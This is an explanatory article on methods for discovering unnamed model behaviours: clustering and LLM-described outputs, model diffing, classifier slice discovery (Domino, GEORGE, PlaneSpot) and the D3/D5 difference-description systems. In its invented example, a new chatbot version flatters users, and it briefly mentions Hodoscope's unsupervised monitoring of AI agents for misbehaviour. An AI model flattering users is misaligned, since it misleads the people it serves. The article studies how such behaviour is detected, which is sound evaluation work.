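# Clustering and Describing Model Behaviour to Find Unexpected Categories

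## How clustering and description are used to find unnamed behaviours

Clustering and description is a family of methods for finding patterns in the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, without deciding beforehand which patterns to look for. An algorithm sorts many outputs into groups of similar ones. A second language model then reads some members of each group and describes in a sentence or so what they have in common. In a related method, the second model reads outputs from two sources, such as an old and a new version of the same chatbot, and describes how they differ. Researchers use both methods to find behaviour that nobody had named or tested for.

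Developers usually examine a model by testing it for specific behaviours. A developer who worries that a chatbot will help burglars, for example, writes a few hundred prompts about burglary and counts the refusals. If the same chatbot has begun to invent book titles, this test won't detect it. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of what a model can do and tests of how it tends to behave both detect only what their designers set out to measure. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* adds that the designers must also know how to measure it. A developer may suspect that a model has become "odd" without knowing what to count.

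There are too many transcripts for people to read. Users were already sending millions of messages a day when *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the system of that name, which the AI company Anthropic uses to group conversations with Claude. Asking another language model to read them and flag anything bad still leaves the problem of deciding what counts as bad, because either the instructions define it or the model uses its own judgement. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes "unsupervised monitoring", in which software directs a person to distinctive groups of actions and the person decides whether any of them is misbehaviour.

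### Eight replies

To illustrate both procedures, suppose a company has replaced its chatbot with a new version and asks both versions the same four questions: how long to boil an egg, whether cooked rice will freeze, how to reset a router, and why a laptop has become slow. A fixed set of questions like this is called a prompt bank. The replies below and the pairs of numbers beside them are invented.

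| No. | Version | Question | Reply | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | egg | Eight minutes for a firm yolk. | (1, 1) |
| 2 | old | rice | Yes, for up to a month. | (2, 1) |
| 3 | old | router | Hold the reset button for ten seconds. | (9, 1) |
| 4 | old | laptop | Too many programs open at startup. Turn some off. | (8, 1) |
| 5 | new | egg | Great question! Eight minutes, then cool it under the tap. | (1, 4) |
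| 6 | new | rice | How sensible not to waste it! Yes, for up to a month, but cool it first. | (2, 4) |
| 7 | new | router | Hold the reset button for ten seconds. | (9, 1) |
| 8 | new | laptop | Smart of you to ask! Too many programs open at startup. Turn some off. | (8, 4) |

### Embedding, clustering and describing one collection

The first procedure ignores the column that says which version wrote what and treats the eight replies as one heap.

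A separate model first converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to give nearby lists to texts with similar meanings, so a computer can measure how similar two texts are by the distance between their lists. In practice, these lists are long. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) uses 1,536 numbers per text, and Hodoscope uses 3,072 by default. Usually, no single number has a meaning that a person could name. The table uses only two numbers per reply, and both have a clear meaning. The first is high when a reply is about computers and low when it is about food, and the second rises with the warmth of the tone. Replies 3 and 7 are word for word the same, so they have the same numbers.

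The next step is to group the texts into clusters. A cluster is a group of texts that an algorithm puts together because their embeddings are close. With the k-means algorithm, researchers choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats both steps until no text changes cluster. With k = 2 and replies 1 and 6 as the starting centres, the first round groups replies 1 and 2 together and puts the other six in the second cluster. The centres then move to (1.5, 1) and roughly (6.2, 2.5). Replies 5 and 6 are now closer to the first centre, so they join replies 1 and 2, and after that no reply changes cluster. The final clusters are the food replies (1, 2, 5, 6) and the computer replies (3, 4, 7, 8). On larger collections, different starting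 centres can lead to a different split.

Density-based clustering treats a cluster as a crowded region with emptier space around it. In the algorithm DBSCAN, the user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Texts with enough neighbours inside the radius form the core of a cluster, texts within the radius of a core text join its cluster, and the rest are left out as noise. With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of two texts (each text counting itself), the eight replies give three clusters: 1 and 2, then 5 and 6, then 3, 4 and 7. Reply 8 is noise because it lies three units from its nearest neighbour. k-means, which cannot leave a text out, put it with the computer replies. A later variant, HDBSCAN, works through many radii at once, so the user doesn't have to pick one. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the manual page of a widely used software library, lists its main settings as the minimum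 cluster size and the minimum number of neighbours. Both algorithms still depend on human choices, and the number or minimum size of the clusters largely determines the granularity, meaning how fine the categories are.

Clustering produces only lists of texts, so a language model called the describer reads a sample from each cluster and writes a description of it. It helps to show the describer texts from outside the cluster too. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, the describer gets ten texts from inside the cluster and ten from outside. A describer given only replies 1, 2, 5 and 6 could well write "short answers to household questions", which is true of all eight replies. If it also saw replies from outside the cluster, it would describe the two k-means clusters as "answers questions about food" and "answers questions about computers".

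Those labels are correct but useless, because the company chose the questions and already knew their topics. It might have wanted to know that three of the replies flatter the person who asked, but the clusters don't show this, because replies about food and computers are farther apart in these embeddings than plain and gushing ones. Zhong and colleagues met the same problem with Hodoscope, where the texts are the actions of AI agents working on software. Raw records of the actions can group by project, when what matters is what the agent was trying to do. They therefore have a language model first rewrite each action as a short summary without the details of the project, and then embed the summaries.

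The same remedy works on the eight replies. An analyst can ask a language model how each reply treats the person who asked. The summary would be something like "answers without comment" for replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and "praises the person and answers" for 5, 6 and 8. After these summaries are embedded and clustered, the describer can label the smaller group "compliments the user for asking", even though no one had written a test for compliments. The analyst doesn't have to name the behaviour in advance, but does have to choose what kind of behaviour to ask about. A question about how certain the replies sound would have produced different summaries and placed different replies close together. Tamkin and colleagues report that in Clio, too, the wording of the summary question influences which conversations end up close together.

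### Proposing and checking a difference

The second procedure keeps the version column and identifies how the old replies differ from the new. Ruiqi Zhong (not the Zhong of Hodoscope), Snell and colleagues (2022) set out its basic form in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. A describer reads a few texts from each side and proposes hypotheses, each a one-sentence claim about a difference. A judge, also a language model, then decides whether each hypothesis fits each text or pair of texts. Some papers use "proposer" or "hypothesizer" for the describer, and "verifier", "discriminator" or "autorater" for the judge.

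The describer and the judge were separated partly for practical reasons. In 2022 the describer could read only ten texts at a time, five from each side, and a sentence that fits ten texts may fit few others. The judge needs to read only one pair at a time, so it can check as many pairs as the budget allows. Models can now read far more at once, but there is still a more basic reason to separate the roles: the texts that suggested a hypothesis cannot also be used as evidence for it.

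Researchers test the describer's hypotheses on held-out data, which are examples kept from the describer and used only for testing. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides each collection in half, one half for exploring and one for validating. Replies to the same prompt resemble each other, so splitting them up could put near-copies of the exploration examples in the validation set. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the prompts, so that all replies to a given prompt stay in the same set.

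In the example, let the describer see the egg and rice replies (1 and 2 from the old version, 5 and 6 from the new) and hold out the router and laptop replies. It might propose these two hypotheses:

- The new version compliments the person who asked.
- The new version gives advice about cooling.

Both fit the four replies perfectly. The judge now receives the held-out replies one at a time, without being told which version wrote them, and answers yes or no for each hypothesis. A simple score, which the 2023 paper calls validity, is the share of new replies that fit minus the share of old replies that fit:

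V = (share of new replies that fit) − (share of old replies that fit)

V runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference. On the replies the describer saw, V is 1 for both hypotheses. One of the two new held-out replies contains a compliment and neither of the old ones does, so the first hypothesis scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. None of the held-out replies mentions cooling, so the second hypothesis, which fit the replies the describer saw only because those prompts happened to be about food, scores 0 and is dropped.

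The compliment finding holds up in the held-out replies, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four replies contains a compliment, and if the two versions behaved identically, that one would still come from the new version half the time. Real studies need many more replies, and a statistical test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

Some judges see both replies to a question side by side and say which fits the hypothesis better. Kempf and colleagues use this approach and randomise the order of the replies, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Their method also combines description with clustering. The describer lists the differences within each pair of replies, an algorithm clusters these differences, and each cluster becomes one hypothesis for the judge. The result is a behavioural diff, a list of plain statements about how two models differ.

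Comparing two versions has one clear advantage over clustering a single set of replies. Both versions answered the same questions, so the topics cancel out, and the compliments show up without anyone having to ask how the replies treat the user. But comparison finds only differences. If the old version had complimented users just as often, the score would have been near zero and the habit would have gone unreported.

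### What to ask of a reported category

Both procedures produce fluent descriptions of chatbot behaviour, but such descriptions are easy to generate. Four questions apply to each one: is the pattern real, is it new and to whom, did it come from the data, and what would the method have missed?

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a striking example does not prove a pattern. "The new version compliments people" is a prediction about replies that nobody has collected yet, so one reply that opens with a compliment is not enough to establish it. Researchers can test the prediction on held-out data, but the judge also makes mistakes, so Pope and colleagues treat it as a noisy measuring device. Testing many hypotheses can also produce false findings. If each false hypothesis has a one in twenty chance of passing, about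 ten out of two hundred will pass. Some researchers therefore try to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

A pattern can be real but already known or obvious. Zhong and colleagues in 2023 give the example of comparing the style of high-scoring and low-scoring essays and learning that the first group "achieves higher scores", which is valid but worthless. In less extreme cases, whether a finding is new depends on the reader. Engineers who trained the new chatbot to be warmer already know about the compliments, but an outside tester may not. A researcher who has followed the literature on flattery in chatbots would recognise this type of behaviour, even if nobody had documented it in this product. A claim of novelty therefore needs to state whether the finding is new to the people who ran the method, to the developer, or to the published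 literature.

It is harder to establish where a hypothesis came from than whether it is true. A describer has learned from a great deal of writing about chatbots, so if it is asked how a new version differs from an old one without being shown any data, it may well answer "longer", "more cautious" and "more flattering". Such answers reflect the describer's prior, which is what it would output about a task before seeing any data. The held-out check does not catch them, because a hypothesis that happens to be true passes whether or not it came from the data. If "more flattering" passes, the new version is more flattering, but a checklist of familiar faults would have found that too, and the purpose of an open-ended search is to find behaviours that are on no checklist. One way to identify hypotheses that may have come from the prior is to collect the describer's answers without the data and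 see which of the reported hypotheses are among them. A strong prior may also hide an unfamiliar behaviour, if the describer mislabels it as "flattering".

Neither procedure can find a behaviour that never reaches the describer. The four questions about eggs, rice, routers and laptops contain nothing about medicine, so if the new version had become careless about drug doses, neither procedure would have shown it. Kempf and colleagues note that, in general, a method that works from outputs cannot find a difference that the outputs do not show. Clustering can also miss rare behaviours, because it depends on repetition. DBSCAN labelled reply 8 as noise because it was alone in its part of the space, so that reply would not have been passed to a describer. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

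## Finding systematic errors in classifiers: Domino and its successors

Before chatbots became the usual subject, researchers looked for unnamed failures in classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a few fixed classes. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so an analyst can look for what the wrong answers have in common.

Some of the early examples came from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) pointed out that medical labels are coarse. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. They found that performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets. One chest X-ray classifier was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors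 insert to treat the condition.

A good average can easily hide a failure like this, as these invented figures show:

| Group | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Collapsed lung, drain visible | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5% |

The average counts every X-ray equally, and patients without a drain make up only 2% of the total. If the classifier missed all twenty of them, overall accuracy would still be 96.9%. Yet these patients need the diagnosis most, because nobody has treated them.

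Classifiers trained on real data can also have large gaps in accuracy between groups. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, trained a classifier to identify blond people in celebrity portraits. It was right 95.7% of the time overall but only 40.3% of the time on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces.

If someone has recorded which portraits show men, they can find this gap with simple arithmetic. Slice discovery is for cases where nobody has recorded the relevant property. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a property and on which the classifier makes unusually many errors. It is easy to find a subset that meets only one of these conditions. A set of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% but may have nothing else in common, and "photos of dogs" is a coherent group but may contain no more errors than any other.

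### Clustering a classifier's own embeddings

GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, uses the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer as an embedding of each image. It then clusters each class separately, so blond faces can split into subgroups but never share a cluster with faces that aren't blond.

Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a classifier trained only to distinguish "blond" from "not blond" has different accuracy on men and women, its embeddings must separate the two groups to some extent. The final answer depends only on the embedding, so two subgroups with identical distributions of embeddings would have identical patterns of answers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering embeddings may still miss some errors, because training pushes a network to discard variation that is irrelevant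 to the task, and this may include the cause of the errors. A fault in how some X-rays were taken could push them towards the wrong answer and leave no other trace in the last layer. They would then lie among other hard cases instead of forming their own cluster. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses information from outside the classifier, such as written reports and patient metadata.

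In every run, one of GEORGE's clusters contained at least 88% of the blond men, but blond men could make up as little as 14% of that cluster, so anyone describing it from a sample would probably not have mentioned men. GEORGE then trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on the cluster where it performs worst. This raised accuracy on blond men from 40.3% to 53.7%, while the same training using the true subgroup labels instead of clusters reached 89.3%.

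In a dataset of skin lesion photographs, GEORGE found a division that the dataset's subgroup labels did not include. Nearly half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the images without a patch further. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with fewer than 7% in each of the other clusters. The classifier did worse on these lesions, which doctors had also found hard to diagnose.

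d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searched for one bad region at a time without dividing up the whole collection. Their method, Spotlight, gives each example i a weight kᵢ, which is 1 at the centre of the region and falls to 0 at its edge. The loss ℓᵢ measures how wrong the model was on that example. An optimiser then moves and resizes the region to solve

maximise (Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ) / (Σᵢ kᵢ), subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

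The fraction is the average loss inside the region. Without the minimum size S, the region could shrink onto the single worst example. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the data for images and 5% for everything else.

They tried this on a model that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently labelled negative because it had learned only from English. Reading the reviews with the highest individual losses would not have revealed this, because almost all of those had a star rating that contradicted the text, such as a high rating on a complaint about a CD. People still had to work out what the reviews in each region had in common. This was hard to do by reading, so they counted which words were unusually frequent.

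### How Domino finds and names a slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) automated the naming as well. Their method, Domino, uses embeddings from a model that handles both images and text. For ordinary photographs this is CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with accompanying text to place a picture close to words that fit it. For X-rays and recordings of brain activity, they trained similar models on doctors' reports.

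Domino then groups the images with a mixture model, which treats the data as randomly generated by picking a slice j with probability pⱼ, then drawing an embedding z, a true label y and a classifier's prediction ŷ from that slice. The embeddings in slice j follow a normal distribution N with centre μⱼ and spread Σⱼ, and each slice has its own frequencies of labels and predictions. Suppose a bird detector often reports birds in photos of empty sky. A slice of these photos would have embeddings near "sky", mostly "no bird" as the true label and mostly "bird" as the prediction.

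Fitting the model means finding the centres, spreads and frequencies that make the actual data most probable. Domino does this by maximising the log-likelihood

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ pⱼ · N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

The outer sum runs over the images and the inner sum over the slices. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count compared with the image's appearance. With γ = 0, the last two factors equal 1 and Domino becomes ordinary clustering, which groups sky photos together whether or not the classifier was right about them. Suppose a photo fits two slices equally well, except that its prediction is three times as likely in one of them. With γ = 1, the odds that the photo belongs to that slice are 3 to 1. With γ = 10, they are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

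A high γ therefore yields groups with many errors of the same kind, though their images may have little else in common, while a low γ yields groups that look coherent but on which the classifier may perform well. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 and advise users to lower it when the groups seem incoherent and raise it when they contain too few errors. Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the predictions differ most from the true labels.

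To name a group, Domino averages the embeddings of the group's images and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. In a group of misclassified birds, this removes most of what all birds share and leaves what distinguishes this group. Domino then compares the result with a list of phrases and returns the best match. For one image collection, the list combined "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. Domino can only choose from the list, so if no phrase describes a failure, it still returns the closest one.

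### Domino's results

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings to test Domino, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one known slice on which the classifier did badly. They created these slices by making a subgroup rare (1% to 10% of its class), correlating the class with an irrelevant attribute, or giving a subgroup many wrong labels. They kept a setting only if accuracy on the slice was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere.

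Domino recovered the slice that the researchers knew was there in 36% of the settings, 12 points more than earlier methods. Its output could still be useful when it missed that slice, because a trained classifier can also fail on other coherent groups that no label records.

For natural images, Domino ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 34.7% of the rare-slice settings, 41.0% of the correlated ones and 39.0% of those with wrong labels. Guessing would almost never do this, since there were thousands of phrases to choose from. The name was in the top ten in roughly half of the settings of each type.

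A much simpler method beat Domino's mixture model on one type of slice, natural images with a correlated attribute, which made up 520 of the 984 natural-image settings. The method sorts images by true class and predicted class and treats each combination as a slice. For example, if a bird detector relies on sky, most of its false alarms are photos of sky without birds, so listing the false alarms is enough to find that slice.

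### Tests with planted slices

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) objected that nobody can count a method's false findings without knowing every slice on which the classifier fails. For their test, SpotCheck, they trained classifiers to detect squares in computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They mislabelled every training picture that had a chosen combination of features, such as a square and a circle. The classifiers were almost always wrong on pictures with that combination and about 99% accurate on the rest, so the planted slices were, as far as possible, the only ones. Researchers later planted behaviours in language models for the same purpose.

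Plumb and colleagues also introduced PlaneSpot, which compresses the classifier's embeddings to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third and clusters the result. They compared it with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow, an earlier method that uses decision trees, on 100 combinations of dataset and classifier with one to three planted slices each. A method got credit for finding a slice if it returned groups that each lay at least 80% inside the slice and together covered at least 80% of it. A returned group counted as a false discovery if it did not lie mainly inside any planted slice.

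They then repeated the experiment with real photographs, planting slices such as "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

| Method | Slices found, synthetic pictures | False discovery rate, synthetic pictures | Slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

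Even with the easier thresholds, every method found far fewer slices in photographs. Domino overtook Spotlight there, partly because CLIP had learned from photographs rather than drawings of squares. The low false discovery rates probably make the methods look better than they are, because they leave out cases in which a method found no planted slice, and because real slices rarely have an accuracy near zero. The photograph experiments have no false discovery rate because their classifiers may have had natural slices that nobody knew about.

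All the methods did worse when a classifier had more slices, and much of the failure came from merging several slices into one group. Most also did worse on narrower slices. Earlier tests, including Domino's, used only one planted slice at a time and so may have made the methods look better than they were.

Plumb and colleagues also described how a coherent group can mislead users. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of photos of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. The user sees a group of photos that all show zebras with people and are all misclassified, and concludes that the classifier can't handle such photos.

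### What people conclude from a slice

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw this kind of false conclusion. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any errors, and studied five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They took 20 slices from Domino and 20 from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they added 20 random samples of photos in which the network had missed the object.

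Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group they looked at the top 20 images, wrote down where they thought the network did badly, and marked the images that matched their description. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for every group.

The researchers then searched for photos that fit each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough matching photos to judge 136 hypotheses. The share that were correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random samples. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant.

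People who looked at unsorted errors still produced a true hypothesis 35% of the time, so a true hypothesis does not prove that the clustering helped. About half of the hypotheses people formed from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong by this standard, although PlaneSpot had performed best in the tests with planted slices.

Domino and PlaneSpot slices were more coherent than random samples. On average, nearly 13 of the 20 images in a slice matched the user's description, compared with about 9 in a random sample, and users found the slices easier to describe. But the number of matching images had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the user's hypothesis was correct. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because, as in the zebra example, a method built to return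 errors picks out the failures within a group and leaves out the successes.

Users also often described the same slice differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, such as one where they all wrote that the network failed on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. So when a single person or language model describes a cluster, that description may be only one of several plausible ones.

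### Slice discovery in 2025 and 2026

The methods behind these results are now several years old, and in newer work language models often propose the slices themselves. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that locate objects in images. A language model first lists likely failures from a short description of the task alone. For bicycles, it might suggest "bicycle at night". It then adds hypotheses based on captions of the actual images. The first list is the describer's prior, in the terms used for language models, and GH-ESD uses it on purpose.

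Some of the hypotheses don't come from the data, so GH-ESD has to test them against the data. A second model, which processes both images and text, scores how well each part of an image fits a hypothesis. GH-ESD keeps the hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises. Its standard test covers many overlapping ranges of scores and uses the steepest rise, which gives a false hypothesis many chances to pass. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also offer a stricter version based on rank correlation and statistical significance.

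GH-ESD was tested on a benchmark built from the errors of five vision models. Three experts defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On object detection, 73% of the top ten examples in GH-ESD's slices were correct, against 63% for the comparison method. However, every prediction outside the 42 slices was replaced with the right answer, so the benchmark contains only failures that the experts had already named and can't show whether a method would find one they had overlooked.

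Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to using a separate model to describe errors, because that model has no access to how the classifier reached its answer. For example, when a classifier mistook a group of women for men, Domino's naming step described the group as "man". Their method requires a classifier that first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. It groups errors by the concepts involved and describes each group with the concepts that distinguish it from the others. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the method revealed that the classifier often misread a 3 on the right as a 2, an error nobody had deliberately introduced.

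Konforti and colleagues also retested the older methods. They ran Domino with an ordinary classifier on bird photos with misleading backgrounds. In Domino's best-matching groups, 53% of the top ten images belonged to the true slice, but only 5% of all the images did, so looking only at the top images would have given far too good an impression of the groups. With concept-based classifiers, CB-SLICE scored up to 83% and 76% on the same two measures. Part of its advantage comes from clustering only misclassified images, among which the true slices are much more common. But it needs a list of concepts in advance, and may not name a failure that no concept on the list describes.

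Other researchers involve a person in the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), the method picks an example and a person judges whether it belongs to the same slice as earlier ones. The experiment used the language model Llama 3.1 to recognise toxic comments, and existing labels replaced the person's answers. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", 250 labels out of about 12,500 were enough to decide membership with 85.8% accuracy. Slices about an identity, such as "female" or "christian", were easier to learn than slices defined by readers' reactions, probably because their members share words. People had defined all of these slices beforehand, so the experiment measured how many labels the method needs to learn a known category.

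Some methods do not depend on a fixed test set. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a program that generates prompts for image generators by combining objects and attributes. The paper reports 247,430 error slices for Stable Diffusion 1.5, far more than anyone could read. Konforti and colleagues rank slices so that people can look at the most promising first. However, their ranking favours coherent groups, and Johnson and colleagues' study gives little reason to expect coherent groups to be the true ones.

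Researchers now apply the same approach to language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for questions that a model gets wrong and clusters the failures. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.864), which the paper interprets as a sign that they fail in more varied ways. But a clustering algorithm may well return more clusters because it has more errors to sort. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) builds a single list of error types from 83 models and 35 datasets, such as omitting required details and misreading the question. These methods all start from answers marked as wrong, so they can't detect a habit such as complimenting users if the chatbot answers every question correctly.

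## Describing how two collections of text differ: D3 and D5

An analyst can compare two collections of text without any right answers, knowing only which collection each text came from, so the comparison can pick up habits that no test would mark as errors. Many later systems copy the design of two that Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues built. They published the first, which later papers call D3, in 2022. They followed it in 2023 with D5, which also takes a goal from the user (the five Ds are driven, discovery, differences, distributions and descriptions). The language models inside both systems are long out of date, so the systems' scores are now mainly useful for showing how much each part of the design contributed.

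### How D3 proposes and ranks hypotheses

D3's describer is GPT-3, a language model that could read only about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time. The prompt contains five texts from each collection and ends with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1" for GPT-3 to complete.

A typical completion would be "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and a judge reading individual texts can't check the second because it is about a whole group. The researchers therefore blocked words such as "group" and cut each completion off at the first comma or full stop.

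Five random texts may not show the difference. For example, if one in ten of a new chatbot's replies contains a compliment, five random replies will include no compliment 59% of the time. D3 therefore first trains a small classifier to predict which collection a text came from, and favours the texts on which the classifier is most confident. It draws ten sets of texts from the top 5% by confidence, ten from the top 20% and ten from all the texts. Two completions for each set give 60 hypotheses.

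Distinctive texts exaggerate the difference, so the judge works with texts drawn at random. For each hypothesis, it reads 400 pairs, with one text from each collection, and answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It then answers again with the two texts swapped. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the score for a pair is

½ × (answer in the original order − answer in the swapped order + 1)

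The score is 1 if the judge picks the text from the expected collection both times, and 0 if it picks the other text both times. If it answers "yes" both times or "no" both times, the score is ½. The average over all pairs estimates how well the hypothesis distinguishes the two collections, and an average of ½ means that it doesn't. D3 reports the five hypotheses with the highest averages.

Neither GPT-3 nor the judge, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, had been trained for this task. The researchers collected 302 hypotheses with GPT-3's help, had GPT-3 generate texts to fit each one, and paid people to check the texts. They then fine-tuned both models on the resulting data.

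### How often D3 matched human descriptions

The main test used 54 existing datasets that sort texts into two classes. People had described one class in each, for example as "is against feminism". D3 received the texts without these descriptions, and the researchers rated its top five hypotheses without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The table counts a dataset as matched if at least one of the five had the same meaning as a human description or came close, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports".

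| Version | Datasets matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large GPT-3, fine-tuned, with judge | 41 | 76% |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned, with judge | 33 | 61% |
| Smaller GPT-3, not fine-tuned, with judge | 17 | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, not fine-tuned, no judge | 4 | 7% |
| Fixed list of hypotheses, with judge | 10 | 19% |

Adding the judge raised the share from 7% to 31% with the same describer. The best version's top-ranked hypothesis alone was a match on 59% of the datasets.

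The last row shows a version of D3 that proposed nothing from the data. Its judge could choose only among hypotheses that the researchers had collected for training. It matched 10 datasets, and for 21 more its best hypothesis had a different meaning but was highly correlated with the right one. So for more than half the datasets, a list drawn up in advance was enough to produce a plausible finding. Reading the data still helped a great deal, since the smaller fine-tuned describer matched 33.

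Some of the D3 descriptions that were rated as failures were better than the human ones. For example, several research groups had used one dataset to test the distinction between subjective and objective sentences. D3 described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review". The researchers reread the paper that introduced the dataset and found that its creators had taken the sentences from plot summaries and reviews. Both descriptions were still rated as unrelated to the human ones. A system can therefore score worse on a benchmark of known answers because it found something that the people who wrote the answers missed.

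In a collection of text messages, D3 found that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". A classifier trained on those messages might or might not rely on this difference. To find out, the researchers gave a spam classifier with 99% accuracy ten of their own work messages, all containing links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links. D3 also found that contradictory statements in a well-known reasoning dataset often contain negations, a pattern other researchers had already published in 2018.

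D3 can also label clusters, by treating one cluster as the first collection and all the others as the second. On ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences, its descriptions distinguished each cluster from the rest with an average accuracy of 0.80. Descriptions by one of the researchers, who had read 20 sentences from each cluster, averaged 0.77. However, the same researcher picked the best of D3's five descriptions for each cluster, so the 0.80 is the accuracy of D3 with a person's help.

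### Validity

D5 keeps the two stages but scores texts one at a time. In its most careful form, three people rate how certain they are that a hypothesis h is true of a text x, from 0 for "certainly no" to 1 for "certainly yes", in steps of a quarter. The average of their ratings is T(h, x), and the validity of the hypothesis is

V(h) = (average of T over collection A) − (average of T over collection B)

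If all the ratings are 0 or 1 and the raters agree, the two averages are the shares of texts in each collection that fit the hypothesis, as in the earlier chatbot example. In an invented example with less certain ratings, collection A contains reviews of a cheap airline, collection B reviews of an ordinary one, and the hypothesis is "mentions lack of legroom".

| Collection | Review | Ratings | T |
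|---|---|---|---|
| A | No legroom at all. | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| A | My knees touched the seat in front. | 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A | Cramped old plane. | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.25 |
| A | They lost my bag. | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | Tight for a tall man like me. | 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | The seat was a bit narrow. | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.25 |
| B | Friendly crew. | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | We left two hours late. | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

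The averages are 2/4 and 1/4, so V = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. When D5 compared reviews of Air Canada with reviews of its low-price subsidiary, the same hypothesis had a validity of 0.16.

Two very different habits can have the same validity. A habit found in 10% of A and none of B has a validity of 0.1, and so does one found in 55% of A and 45% of B. The first is rare but a sure sign that a text came from A, while the second is common but barely helps identify which collection a text came from. Kempf and colleagues therefore measure separately how often a behaviour appears and how reliably it identifies the right model.

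Human ratings cost too much to use on every hypothesis, so D5 first uses a fine-tuned language model to screen them. The screening uses the exploration half of the data, which also supplies the describer's examples. Across D5's collection of real problems, 3,296 hypotheses passed the screening. The researchers picked 21 that were relevant, that laypeople could judge and that seemed likely to hold up, and spent about $1,500 on human ratings of held-out texts. Thirteen of the 21 passed this second test, after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Because the researchers chose the 21 by hand, this result is weak evidence about how many of the other 3,275 are true.

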